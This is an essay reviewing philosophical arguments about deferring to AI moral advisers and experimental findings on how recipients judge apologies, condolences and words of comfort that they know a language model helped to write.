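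In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen distinguishes forming a belief on someone's word from keeping it for years on that basis alone. Nobody minds if a friend's word is still a person's only reason, after twenty years, for believing something about the habits of arctic foxes. But it is disappointing if the friend's word is still their only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. On this account, Ruth does nothing terrible by following the chatbot tonight, but she would fail if she never went back to ask why its advice was right.

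Mühlhoff's charge of moral abdication is harsher. If Anna asks Ruth why she told her, "the chatbot said I should" is not a justification. He also argues that interfaces can hide how much judgment someone has delegated. Ruth might type "help me tell my friend about her husband's affair" and believe she is asking only for wording. But she saw only a kiss, and the draft may already describe it as an affair and be worded as if Anna should hear about it now, by text message.

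### When someone else bears the risk

In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a better judge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth would decide correctly in 70 of 100 cases like this one and the adviser in 85. If she decides alone, she doubles the risk of a wrong decision from 15% to 30%. Anna bears much of that risk, while Ruth gains a better understanding of friendship and secrets.

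Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and he traces this to the emotions that go with moral judgment. People want Ruth to be troubled by Paul's deception of Anna. If she defers, she may care only about doing whatever turns out to be right. Philosophers call the first kind of concern *de re*, about the thing itself, and the second *de dicto*, about whatever fits the description. *De dicto* concern may well be a flaw in Ruth, but it hardly gives her a reason to take chances with Anna's marriage. Knutzen agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless, but adds that when nothing is urgent a person can wait and think more.

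The duty applies only if Ruth has good reason to think the adviser judges better than she does. She can't easily check its record, because she would need to recognise the right answers herself. She could test it on questions she is sure about, as Howell suggests for human experts, or rely on other people's tests. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two scored the models against a reference answer, such as the majority view of a crowd or the opinion of experts. Nearly all used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

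Real users often leave out relevant facts. Anna may once have said that she would never want to know about an affair, and Ruth may not think to mention it. Even a model with an excellent record on prepared cases could then give an answer that fits what Ruth described but not her actual situation. Newer models may well score higher on these tests, but that wouldn't show that they notice what a user has omitted.

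### Advisers that don't hand down verdicts

Some defenders of moral advice from machines want a machine that helps people follow their own principles rather than one that simply issues verdicts. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that people often fall short of standards they already hold. For example, someone who wants to recycle a cup puts it in the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of, and racist intuitions distort the judgments even of committed egalitarians. Their proposed adviser would take the user's principles, gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well each complies with them. Every recommendation would have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", which they believe respects and even strengthens the user's autonomy.

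Howell calls reliance on such an adviser derivative deference. In his example, a person asks a priest who shares their values whether to lie to their parents about how good they were as parents. The priest acts as a "moral calculator", adding up considerations that the person already accepts. Howell finds this less troubling than foundational deference, in which a person adopts the adviser's values. But the recycling example makes the adviser's job look easier than it often is, because the user lacks only information. Ruth has most of the facts she is likely to get but finds them hard to weigh.

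Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object to having people simply obey a moral machine. People disagree about which ethical theory it should use, and its designers may make mistakes. It would also preserve today's morality, when moral progress depends on dissent. A machine built on the common opinion of the early nineteenth century might have gone on endorsing slavery. They also argue that computers lack the emotional sensitivity that moral judgment requires. In their example, a man on a beach is about to boil some creatures that look like mussels when they speak to him, and he may be so touched that he changes his mind. They expect a computer to advise treating the creatures as mussels. A current language model would probably advise against boiling them, but that wouldn't show that it had felt anything.

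Their alternative is an assistant that questions the user, as Socrates did, and leaves the decision to them. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, says the aim should be to increase people's capacity to decide reflectively, not to influence their behaviour directly. Vallor similarly suggests that AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or give them feedback on whether their habits match their ideals. She calls the result "upskilling".

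### Ruth's question, asked three ways

If Ruth takes her question to a model that gives verdicts, she types three sentences and it replies that she should tell Anna this week, in person. She has used a little judgment in choosing which facts to include, and she will still need courage and tact to have the conversation. But she hasn't weighed Anna's interest in knowing against the damage she might do, or decided whether one kiss is enough evidence. If she then asks for a script, she also gives up some of the practice in being tactful.

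A principle-applier would first prompt Ruth to say what she cares about. She says that honesty between friends matters most to her, then sparing people pain, then staying out of other people's marriages. Based on those principles, it ranks telling Anna first, giving Paul a week to tell her himself second, and staying silent last. Ruth has practised putting her values into words, which many people rarely do, and has seen an option she may not have considered.

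But Ruth hasn't practised applying those values, and she might have learned most from doing so. When people see what a principle requires, they often discover that they don't hold it quite as they stated it. Giubilini and Savulescu hope their adviser would help with this by bringing users closer to reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted their principles and their judgments about cases until they agree. That works if Ruth is troubled by the ranking and revises her list. But the adviser would also remember her answers and reuse them, so next time she might not have to state her values.

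The questioner asks Ruth how sure she is of what she saw, what Anna has said about such things in the past, and whether Ruth would feel differently if she liked Paul more. It gives no ranking. The second question reminds Ruth that Anna once said over dinner that she would never want to know. Ruth has to decide for herself whether that remark still counts now that the marriage may really be in trouble. Of the three assistants, the questioner gives her the most practice in noticing, weighing and deciding.

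It also has the most serious drawbacks. Ruth may reason carefully and still get it wrong, and Anna could fairly object, given Enoch's argument, to being used as an exercise in moral reasoning. If Anna and Paul are signing a mortgage tomorrow morning, an hour of questions may be worse than a quick verdict. A leading question such as "Wouldn't you want to know?" also pushes Ruth towards telling Anna almost as firmly as an instruction would.

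An ordinary chatbot can fill any of these roles, depending on the prompt, and it often gives reasons with its verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that a listener mainly defers to from a cooperative kind, and argues that the cooperative kind can produce understanding. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) similarly distinguish accepting advice because of who gives it from accepting it because the reasons seem good, and note that people often do both at once. Ruth could therefore learn a good deal from a verdict with an explanation if she reads the explanation and argues with it. Experiments are needed to show whether most users do this. In those by Landes and colleagues, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons.

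### Friends, clergy and columnists

Defenders can say that people have always taken such questions to friends, priests and newspaper columnists, and that moral skill has survived. Some of the advice was certainly just a bare verdict, and a columnist who had never met Anna would have known no more about her than a chatbot does.

A human adviser isn't always available, however. A columnist answers a few letters a week, and a friend may be asleep or tired of the subject, so in the past people had to settle most of their moral questions alone. A chatbot answers at any hour, as often as anyone likes. If skill depends on how many occasions people handle themselves, this availability could matter more than the quality of any single answer. But it also helps some people, because someone with no friend to ask, or whose only confidant is Paul's sister, is better off with the chatbot than with nobody.

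A chatbot also advises millions of people at once. Suppose 1,000 people face Ruth's dilemma and each asks a different friend, who has a one in five chance of being wrong. About 200 people will get bad advice, and rarely fewer than 160 or more than 240. If all 1,000 ask one equally reliable adviser that gives everyone the same answer, either everybody gets bad advice or nobody does. Over many dilemmas, the average number of people who get bad advice is the same, but a shared mistake affects more people at once and is harder to notice because nobody has heard a different answer. Real chatbots fall between these two cases, since there are several and their answers vary with the wording of the question.

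The adviser has no stake in the relationship either. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a merit, and it can be one, because a mutual friend might tell Ruth to keep quiet just to save the summer holiday. But people with a stake usually know more, and they have reason to advise carefully. The friend may have heard Anna's remark over dinner, will have to face Anna afterwards, and could lose a friendship over careless advice.

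Asking a person also gives that person practice in moral thinking. If Ruth phones her sister, the sister has to think about loyalty and privacy too, and she may disagree. Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022) rejects the usual explanations of what is wrong with moral testimony, including lack of understanding and lack of virtue, and looks instead to how people govern their moral life together. Landes and colleagues read her as objecting that people who defer contribute less to their moral community. When Ruth asks a chatbot instead of her sister, neither woman has to explain her view to the other.

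## How recipients judge an apology they know a model helped to write

The woman who lied about the birthday could add a line to her four-paragraph apology admitting that ChatGPT helped her write it. Critics of borrowed apologies expect a disclosure penalty, meaning that recipients think less of a message or its sender once they learn about the AI. Defenders say that meaning the words is enough, and a friend who agreed would have no reason to think less of the letter.

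Experiments can show how readers judge an apology but not whether they judge it correctly, since a reader may doubt someone who is truly sorry. Their judgment still matters to the sender, because an apology the victim doesn't believe is unlikely to repair much.

### Apologies between colleagues

Some of the earliest evidence concerns workplaces where people don't all share a first language. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies in which participants read about a conflict at work and the apology that followed. Participants found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive when the person apologising had chosen to use AI tools for the message. It didn't help if the person admitted using them. The paper appeared about three months after ChatGPT's release, so the tools in the scenarios were presumably less capable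 than today's.

Participants made one exception, finding the apology no less authentic if the person had used only one of three available tools. Glikson and Asscher think limited use suggests the final wording is still close to what the person originally meant to say. For example, a man who writes an apology to a colleague in Portuguese and has software translate it has already decided what to admit and how sorry to sound. If software also adjusts the tone and suggests what to include, the colleague can't tell how much of the apology came from him.

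This exception suggests that readers care more about which part of the work the sender did than about how much effort the sender saved, which is encouraging for assisted drafting. But another explanation may be that colleagues expect less of each other than friends do, which would fit the unease about informal messages in the diary study by Fu and colleagues.

### What an AI label changes

Readers could penalise an AI-assisted apology for two reasons. They might infer that the sender is cold or calculating for letting software apologise, or they might learn less about the sender from the message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. In their terms, the message loses signal diagnosticity, which is how well it helps readers tell a warm sender from a cold one.

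In their first experiment, 119 people in the United States imagined planning neighbourhood events with a friend called John. One of them ran an event while the other helped, and a community meeting then criticised it harshly. John sent a short text afterwards, apologising for his part if the participant had run the event, or blaming the participant if he had run it himself. A random half of the participants also saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written all the texts, and the wording was the same with or without the label.

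Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John had, and then how likely a cold person would be. From each participant's two ratings, $R_{\text{warm}}$ and $R_{\text{cold}}$, the researchers calculated a score called signal validity:

$$\text{signal validity for warmth} = \frac{R_{\text{warm}}}{R_{\text{warm}} + R_{\text{cold}}}$$

Ratings of 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one give 9/12, or 0.75, so the message is fairly strong evidence of a warm sender. Ratings of 6 and 6 give 0.5, as do 2 and 2, and the message is then no evidence either way. Scores below 0.5 suggest a cold sender. The formula is essentially the one for the reader's confidence in remorse in the earlier signalling example, with $p$ set at one half and the ratings used as rough substitutes for the shares of people who would write.

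The apology's average score fell from 0.75 without the label to 0.50 with it, so a message that had been good evidence of warmth became no evidence either way. The blaming text's average rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but that change was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 30 people, so a real difference of that size could easily have gone undetected.

A second, preregistered experiment with 280 people directly measured how warm John seemed. It added two messages about an event that people at the meeting had praised. John thanked the participant in one message and took the credit in the other. Participants rated him on eight traits, such as kind, trustworthy and unfriendly, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a warmth score from 1 to 7.

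| John's message | No label | AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The averages and spreads that Khadpe and colleagues report imply a Cohen's *d* of about 1.3 for the apology and 0.9 for the thanks, both large. An effect of 1.3 means that, about 82% of the time, a random reader of the unlabelled apology would rate John as warmer than a random reader of the labelled one would.

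Readers seem to have given John's message less weight in judging him when it was labelled as written with AI, whether it reflected well or badly on him. He scored 1.75 points higher for apologising than for blaming when the messages had no label, but only 0.53 points higher when they did. If readers had taken the use of AI as a sign of coldness, the label should have made John seem colder whatever he wrote. Instead, his scores for the brag and the blame rose slightly, by amounts that chance could explain, although they were near the middle of the scale and had plenty of room to fall.

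With only about 35 people in each group, the data don't rule out a fall of about a third of a point for the brag and the blame. That would be much less than the fall for the apology, but it would mean that using AI in itself counted slightly against John. Later work from the University of Michigan found a similar asymmetry, with people more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones (Dunn, 2026, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*).

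Khadpe and colleagues link their result to a 2020 study by Hohenstein and Jung, which found that recipients who knew AI had helped with the messages held the sender less responsible when a conversation went badly. A sender might welcome that after a harsh text, but it is less welcome in an apology, which is supposed to accept responsibility.

### Readers who believe the feeling is real

The 139 people who saw a label in the second experiment also said why they thought John had used AI. The researchers identified 145 reasons in their answers. The most common, mentioned 73 times, was that he needed help finding the right words. Another 30 were about the sensitivity of the subject and 22 about lack of time. Only 20 were about not caring, even if the 11 that mentioned laziness are counted with the 9 that mentioned a disregard for the other person.

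So most readers accepted something close to the defenders' account, that John had the feeling but struggled to express it. The label still made him seem less warm when he apologised or said thank you. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people expect strong feelings to be easy to put into words, so they take needing help as a sign of a weaker feeling. The earlier costly-signalling example depends on the same assumption.

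The label also lowered readers' average rating of John's competence from 4.70 to 4.09, with no clear difference between types of message. Readers apparently thought he was bad at expressing himself, which is different from thinking he didn't care.

No participant read a version in which a friend had helped John with the wording, so the experiments can't show how much of the penalty comes from the AI and how much from getting help at all.

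### Apologies compared with recipes and computer code

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. The tasks included practical ones, such as writing computer code, a daily schedule or a dinner recipe, and socio-relational ones, such as writing a love letter, an apology or wedding vows. People who used AI often made a worse impression, and their perceived character suffered most when the task was socio-relational. Participants saw those who used it for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They also thought less of the work itself when it was outsourced.

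The difference between tasks fits the idea of signal diagnosticity. A recipe is poor evidence of its writer's warmth, so using AI does little to weaken that evidence. Claessens and colleagues think reduced effort matters partly because people value time and energy, but also because it suggests that the message is less authentically the sender's own and that the sender cares less about the task. Their explanation is somewhat harsher because readers think worse of a sender who seems to care less, whereas weaker evidence only leaves them unsure.

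Love letters, apologies and vows are all warm messages, so lower ratings for them fit either explanation. Khadpe's participants seldom mentioned a lack of care when they explained John's behaviour in their own words. People might agree more readily that a sender seems uncaring when they are asked to rate it on a scale. The label in those experiments also mentioned only "parts" of the message, which leaves John a larger share of the work than if he had outsourced the whole apology.

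According to the University of Kent's summary of the studies, people thought less of AI users even when the users finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were open about it. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, adds that this was true even when the writing was good. One study was designed to show AI use in its best light. As Gonzales describes it in *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, the user asked the AI only for ideas and feedback, copied nothing word for word and was fully transparent. When the task was an apology, a love letter or vows, participants still rated this person as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who hadn't used AI. For code and recipes, they thought the person had made less effort but was no less moral or warm.

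### How much help is too much

This differs from Glikson and Asscher's finding that limited use did no harm, perhaps because someone can use AI a little and still delegate the part that readers care about. If the woman asks a chatbot for ideas about her apology, she may learn from its reply that the lie hurt more than the absence, instead of working that out herself. A translator, human or machine, doesn't give her that kind of help. If that is the reason, both results fit the critics' view that an apology is valuable partly because the offender has thought about the wrong. The studies also differ in country, year and type of relationship, and any of these could explain the contrast.

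Some readers object even when AI wrote only a small share of a text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected comments from people who had read a text and then learned what share of it AI had written. One reader lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness and sincerity after learning the share was 10%. Another, told it was 20%, thought the text seemed well written but now felt it "lacked a soul". A third said it was better to use AI only to make the writing clearer. These texts were written for purposes such as convincing someone, and an apology might well provoke stronger objections.

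In interviews, people who use AI themselves judged others' use of it more kindly. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on handling a relationship. A few disliked the idea of others doing the same, and one called it a shortcut in building a relationship with her. But most took it as a sign of effort and care. One woman, Kelly, almost cried when she discovered her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her, because her mother was trying so hard to get closer.

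These interviewees had all chosen to use AI, so they had reason to approve of it. They were also talking about using it for advice, and most didn't want it to write or polish their words in close relationships because the results sounded artificial. Culture probably doesn't fully explain their more favorable view, since Cao and Li found that clues of AI use made an apology seem less sincere to mostly student participants in China (reported in Lee, 2026, *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*).

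Kelly was probably also making a different comparison from the participants in the experiments, who judged an AI user against someone who had done the same task without AI. She seems to have compared her mother with a mother who hadn't tried. That comparison is the relevant one for a remorseful person who would otherwise say nothing, but Khadpe and colleagues had no group in which John stayed silent. An apology with an AI label may well be worse than an unaided one and still much better than none.

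### When a company apologises

Few people imagine that a chief executive works hard on the wording of a company's apology, so if AI-written apologies were penalized only because the offender put in less effort, the penalty should be small for companies. Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025), in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, showed 464 people apologies from a company in a crisis. The apologies were attributed to AI, to a human or to no particular author, and were written in either a warm or a competent tone.

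People found the apology less sincere and felt more negative emotions when they thought AI rather than a human had written it. Both reactions were linked to lower trust and less forgiveness. A warm tone made the human apology more effective and also reduced the harm from AI authorship. *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*, from the University of Kansas, similarly reports that people found a news release about a corporate crisis more credible, and the company more trustworthy, when they believed a human had written the release.

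A communications officer who had nothing to do with the offence often writes a company's apology. That officer's effort is no evidence that the people responsible are sorry, yet readers preferred the human text. They may want a person to have thought about the harm. They may also be relying on what psychologists call a machine heuristic, a ready-made assumption such as that machines have no feelings. In either case, the result counts against defenders' expectation that readers will treat AI like any other ghostwriter, though less so if readers took "human" to mean the executives themselves.

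The benefit of a warm tone is harder to explain with signalling theory. A model can produce a warm apology as easily as a competent one, so a reader looking only for evidence of remorse would ignore the difference. People evidently respond to kind words to some extent even when they know how little effort the words took.

### From imagined offences to real ones

Almost all these results come from vignettes, and the imagined offence could be slight. John, for example, had only helped with a project that other people disliked. Someone whose friend has lied to her is angrier than a participant reading a vignette, knows much more about the offender and has more to lose if the remorse is false. She might examine the letter more closely than any participant did, or be so relieved to receive it that she hardly cares who wrote it.

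Friendship could also increase or reduce the penalty. In the stories that Szanton and colleagues used, which had nothing to do with AI, people took a more favourable view of an offender's response when the relationship was close. A friend may give the woman the same benefit of the doubt and assume she used ChatGPT because she was upset. But friends also know how the other person writes, and may feel they are owed more than a stranger is. After twenty years, the friend has plenty of other evidence about whether the woman is warm, so one weakened signal should change the friend's opinion less than it changed participants' opinion of John, whom they knew only from a few lines of text.

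The labels are artificial too, and a participant who sees one just before rating the sender may guess what the study is about. A label as vague as the one on John's messages lets readers imagine anything from a corrected comma to a message the sender barely read. When Zhu and Molnar gave readers no information about authorship, as in everyday life, the penalty disappeared.

Forgiveness is the most important outcome of an apology, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Khadpe and colleagues measured impressions of John but didn't test whether people would treat him differently. Glikson and Asscher asked people how willing they would be to forgive someone in a scenario, and the answers may reflect good manners. *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, a study of apologies that accompany a social rejection, illustrates this problem. In it, 426 people watched a video of a rejection and predicted how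 the rejected person, Taylor, would respond. When the video included an apology, they thought Taylor was more likely to express forgiveness (4.46 against 4.04) but no more likely to feel it (3.42 against 3.40).

*Neural Correlates of Receiving an Apology and Active Forgiveness*, a brain-imaging study, measured forgiveness as a choice. Players who had answered questions wrongly could send a message to another player, who then decided whether to forgive them. Recipients forgave more than twice as often after an apology as after a message that didn't apologise. An apology can therefore change what people do as well as what they say on a questionnaire, but all the senders were human, so the study didn't test whether an apology from a chatbot would work as well.

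## How recipients judge AI-written condolences and words of comfort

On 16 February 2023 a diversity office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed the college about a shooting at Michigan State University, in which a gunman had killed three students and injured five others. A credit in small print near the signatures of two deans and a graduate assistant read, "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023." The associate dean apologised the next day for "poor judgment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). Both deans stepped back from their roles while the college investigated. They returned on 11 April, according to the student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023).

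A student whose sister attended Michigan State saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". Besides the lack of effort, readers objected to the message itself. CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* describes complaints that it was impersonal and generic. The message's first sentence presented the deaths as a reminder to create inclusive environments, and much of the rest was also about inclusion. An administrator could have written the same thing unaided and still upset people, so we can't tell from this case how much of the anger was about the line crediting ChatGPT. Vignette experiments can separate reactions to a message's content from reactions to the use of AI.

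### Trust in a letter about a dead dog

Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, ran such an experiment before ChatGPT existed. Each of 147 online workers read 12 emails and imagined receiving them. Four were customers' questions about a product, four were party invitations, and four consoled a friend whose pet had died. The researchers had written all the emails, but they told a third of the participants that the sender had written them, a third that a "smart auto-complete system" had helped the sender, and a third that an advanced AI system had written them on the sender's behalf. After each email, participants answered three questions, which the researchers averaged into a trust score from 1 to 5.

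| Email | Sender alone | Auto-complete helped | AI wrote it | Drop, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product question | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 0.28 |
| Party invitation | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Condolence | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 0.41 |

Trust fell as the AI's supposed share of the writing grew. But AI-written condolences scored much higher than AI-written product questions, though Liu and colleagues had expected them to score lower. The researchers suspect that people trust AI writing more when it seems intimate. That would be hard to reconcile with the later finding by Claessens and colleagues that using AI damages a person's image most when the task is personal.

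The conflict arises mostly because participants answered different questions about each type of email. For a condolence, they said whether the sender understood the loss, was concerned for the friend and believed what they wrote. For a product question, they said whether the customer would buy the product, had asked for all the information they needed and was hiding anything. A participant could doubt that a customer would buy a tomato plant without distrusting the customer. Condolences also outscored product questions by at least as much when no AI was involved, so the gap can't reflect special trust in AI condolences.

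The drop within each row is a better measure of the disclosure penalty, and it was largest for condolences. But the drops did not differ statistically significantly from each other, so the study neither contradicts Claessens and colleagues nor adds much support. Some of its averages are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives an overall score of 3.82 for product questions, but the three equally sized groups in the table average 3.24.

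One of the condolences recalled how the dog, Spot, used to fetch a ball with Jimmy, and offered to share an album of photographs. Readers could still learn something about the sender from such details, even when the message carries an AI label. The details may also have distracted people from the label. Ten computer science students who had taken the same survey were interviewed, and one said that a line about a pet on someone's lap felt so natural that he forgot a system had supposedly helped. Yet all ten thought AI should not write such a message by itself. People may therefore disapprove of the practice in general and still respond warmly to a particular letter.

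### Taylor's message and the florist's card

None of this shows whether people object to AI specifically or to any outside help. *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), by Bingjie Liu with Kang and Wei, addressed that question by asking 208 adults to imagine getting a message from a friend called Taylor. Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that participants thought Taylor had made less effort when AI helped. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports no significant difference between help from AI and help from another person in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or appropriateness.

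If people objected only to the use of AI, help from a human should have done less harm than help from AI. The experiment found no significant difference between the two, but this doesn't establish that they were equally harmful. With about 70 people in each of three groups, the experiment would miss a true difference of *d* = 0.3 more often than it would detect one, so there could still be a moderate extra penalty for AI.

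In the first experiment in *The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025), 120 people read about Anna, who was in hospital either because she had just had her first child or because she was terminally ill. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers and a printed note that ended "I'm with you with all my heart." Participants rated the note from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning that Roberta had either written it herself, used ChatGPT or asked the florist to write it.

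| Who wrote the note | Authenticity before | Authenticity after | Respect before | Respect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 | 4.42 | 3.40 |
| Florist | 3.80 | 2.15 | 4.35 | 3.60 |

The note's authenticity rating fell by 1.70 points when readers learned that ChatGPT had written it and by 1.65 when they learned that the florist had. The declines in authenticity and respect did not differ significantly between ChatGPT and the florist, although the article's summary stresses that they were steepest for ChatGPT. Learning that Roberta wrote the note also made it seem more creative (from 2.50 to 2.98), even though the wording was the same.

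Defenders of AI help predicted that a human ghostwriter would do about as much damage as a chatbot, and both experiments fit that prediction. But the ghostwriter did a lot of damage, which is awkward for them. Unlike a printed card verse, though, this note seemed to be in Roberta's own words.

Effort is one plausible cause, and authorship is another. If Roberta asks a florist to write the note, she does less work, but she also doesn't choose the words. To separate the two, researchers could compare a note Roberta wrote in 20 seconds with one she spent an hour perfecting with ChatGPT. If readers preferred the quick note, authorship would matter more to them than effort.

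The size of the fall also needs some caution, because participants rated the same note twice with one new fact in between, which made it fairly obvious what they were supposed to react to. Respect fell by 0.20 even when the new fact was that Roberta had written the note herself, so some of the fall may come from asking twice. Liu and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant only one account of who wrote the emails, and they found a penalty for condolences about a quarter as large, although they asked different questions.

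Dorigoni and Giardino added Google as a source in a second, exploratory experiment with 40 people. The friend again came first, and the florist, Google and AI didn't differ significantly overall. This experiment adds very little because the method section describes two groups ranking all four sources, while the results section describes four groups that each saw one source. The authenticity scores for the friend and for AI are also identical to the before and after scores for ChatGPT in the first experiment, including the standard deviations.

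### Comfort straight from a chatbot

Someone who is upset can also turn directly to a chatbot, with no human sender, and much of the research on "AI empathy" is about that situation. The chatbots' replies do well in these studies. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools many earlier ones) in which AI had an advantage over humans of *d* = 0.55 in short empathic replies. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, people felt more heard after replies from language models (5.43) than after those from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39).

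Labelling a reply as AI-written reduces this advantage. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, describe two of the best-known experiments. Yin and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and showed them a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Bing's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, as long as people believed a human had written the replies. Rubin and colleagues (2025) also varied the label separately from the true author. People saw less empathy in a reply when they believed it came from AI, mainly because they didn't think the author shared their feelings or cared about them. They would also wait considerably longer for a human reply rather than take an immediate one from AI.

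*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured how close people felt to a new acquaintance, rather than how they judged words of comfort. In two studies, 492 students exchanged written answers with a partner. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, using either real students or a Google language model. When the questions were personal and everyone believed the partner was human, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI and 3.85 with the real students. The AI's answers contained more talk about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. But the AI was playing invented students, so its disclosures were fictional.

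Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether or not it was true. The reported spreads imply a small effect (*d* of about 0.25). Participants also wrote shorter answers when told this, about 182 words instead of 198, so part of the label's effect may come from people putting less into the conversation. The full title's claim that AI does better "only when labelled as human" is stronger than the evidence, because the test of whether the label changed the difference between AI and human partners was not significant.

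### When the advantage survives the label

In two experiments, Festor and colleagues found that readers could rate AI advice above human advice even when they knew which was which. Participants judged advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, written by people or by GPT-4, under labels that were sometimes false. In the first experiment, with 641 people, honestly labeled AI advice scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.64 for honestly labeled human advice. The second experiment, with 500 people, used more prominent labels and found that an AI label lowered ratings, but about half as much (*d* = 0.26) as having a human write the advice (*d* = 0.53).

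These participants were judging advice given to someone else, and many paid little attention to where it came from. In the first experiment, 288 of the original 931 couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author. Festor and colleagues also caution that people in acute need of empathy might react differently.

In a study by Shi and colleagues that came closer to real need, participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. A random draw then decided which partner they got, and they knew which it was. Among those who had chosen the AI, people who talked to it for five minutes rated their partner 0.72 points higher for empathy than people who talked to a person for the same time. Among those who had chosen a person, the AI was rated no higher than human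 partners. A separate model graded the transcripts and rated the AI equally empathic with both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

A label may therefore do little harm when someone has sought out an AI. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily ChatGPT conversations on personal subjects also shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans. That shift may help people who have nobody to call, though it could be a loss for those with patient friends.

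### A friend's letter is a different thing

Much of the comfort in a friend's condolence comes from knowing that the friend thought of you, so AI's success at comforting strangers doesn't mean that friends should let ChatGPT write their condolences. A widow who tells a chatbot about her husband wants a reply that shows an understanding of what she has said, and she knows that no one is on the other end. When a neighbour writes to her, better wording can't replace the neighbour's having thought of her, and "I don't know what to say" may be enough if it plainly comes from the neighbour.

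The human comparison is also different, because the people AI outperformed in Shi's and Kleinert's studies were strangers to the participants. Shi and colleagues noticed that more of their participants preferred a human when a survey question didn't specify who the human was, perhaps because they pictured a close friend or a therapist. None of these experiments compared a chatbot's reply with a clumsy note from someone who had known the dead person for decades.

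Disclosure also means different things in the two cases. The widow learns what she is talking to when a chatbot's reply is labelled, but she learns that the neighbour did less than she had supposed when the letter is. She also didn't choose to have an AI write the letter, so she is more like Shi's participants who wanted a person and got an AI than those who got the AI they asked for. That comparison is loose, though, because the letter still comes from a neighbour, who may bring round a meal.

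Well-written text could even become a disadvantage when many people send it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes both the appeal of these messages and their sameness. Experiments usually show each participant only one reply or a handful, but a widow may get thirty letters in a week. If ten of the senders used the same chatbot, she could notice the same pattern in all ten letters. The Vanderbilt email suggests that a stock pattern can quickly come across as indifference after a death.

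### Imagined grief

None of these studies set out to recruit recently bereaved people or tested a doctor's letter to a dead patient's family. In the studies of friends who use AI, participants only imagined that a pet had died or that a friend was in trouble, or read a note to someone else. The chatbot studies are somewhat better, since several began with an upsetting experience of the participant's own. Liu and colleagues asked whether participants or someone close to them had lost a pet. Across all their emails, people with experience of the subject trusted the sender slightly more, but this doesn't show how grief affects the AI penalty.

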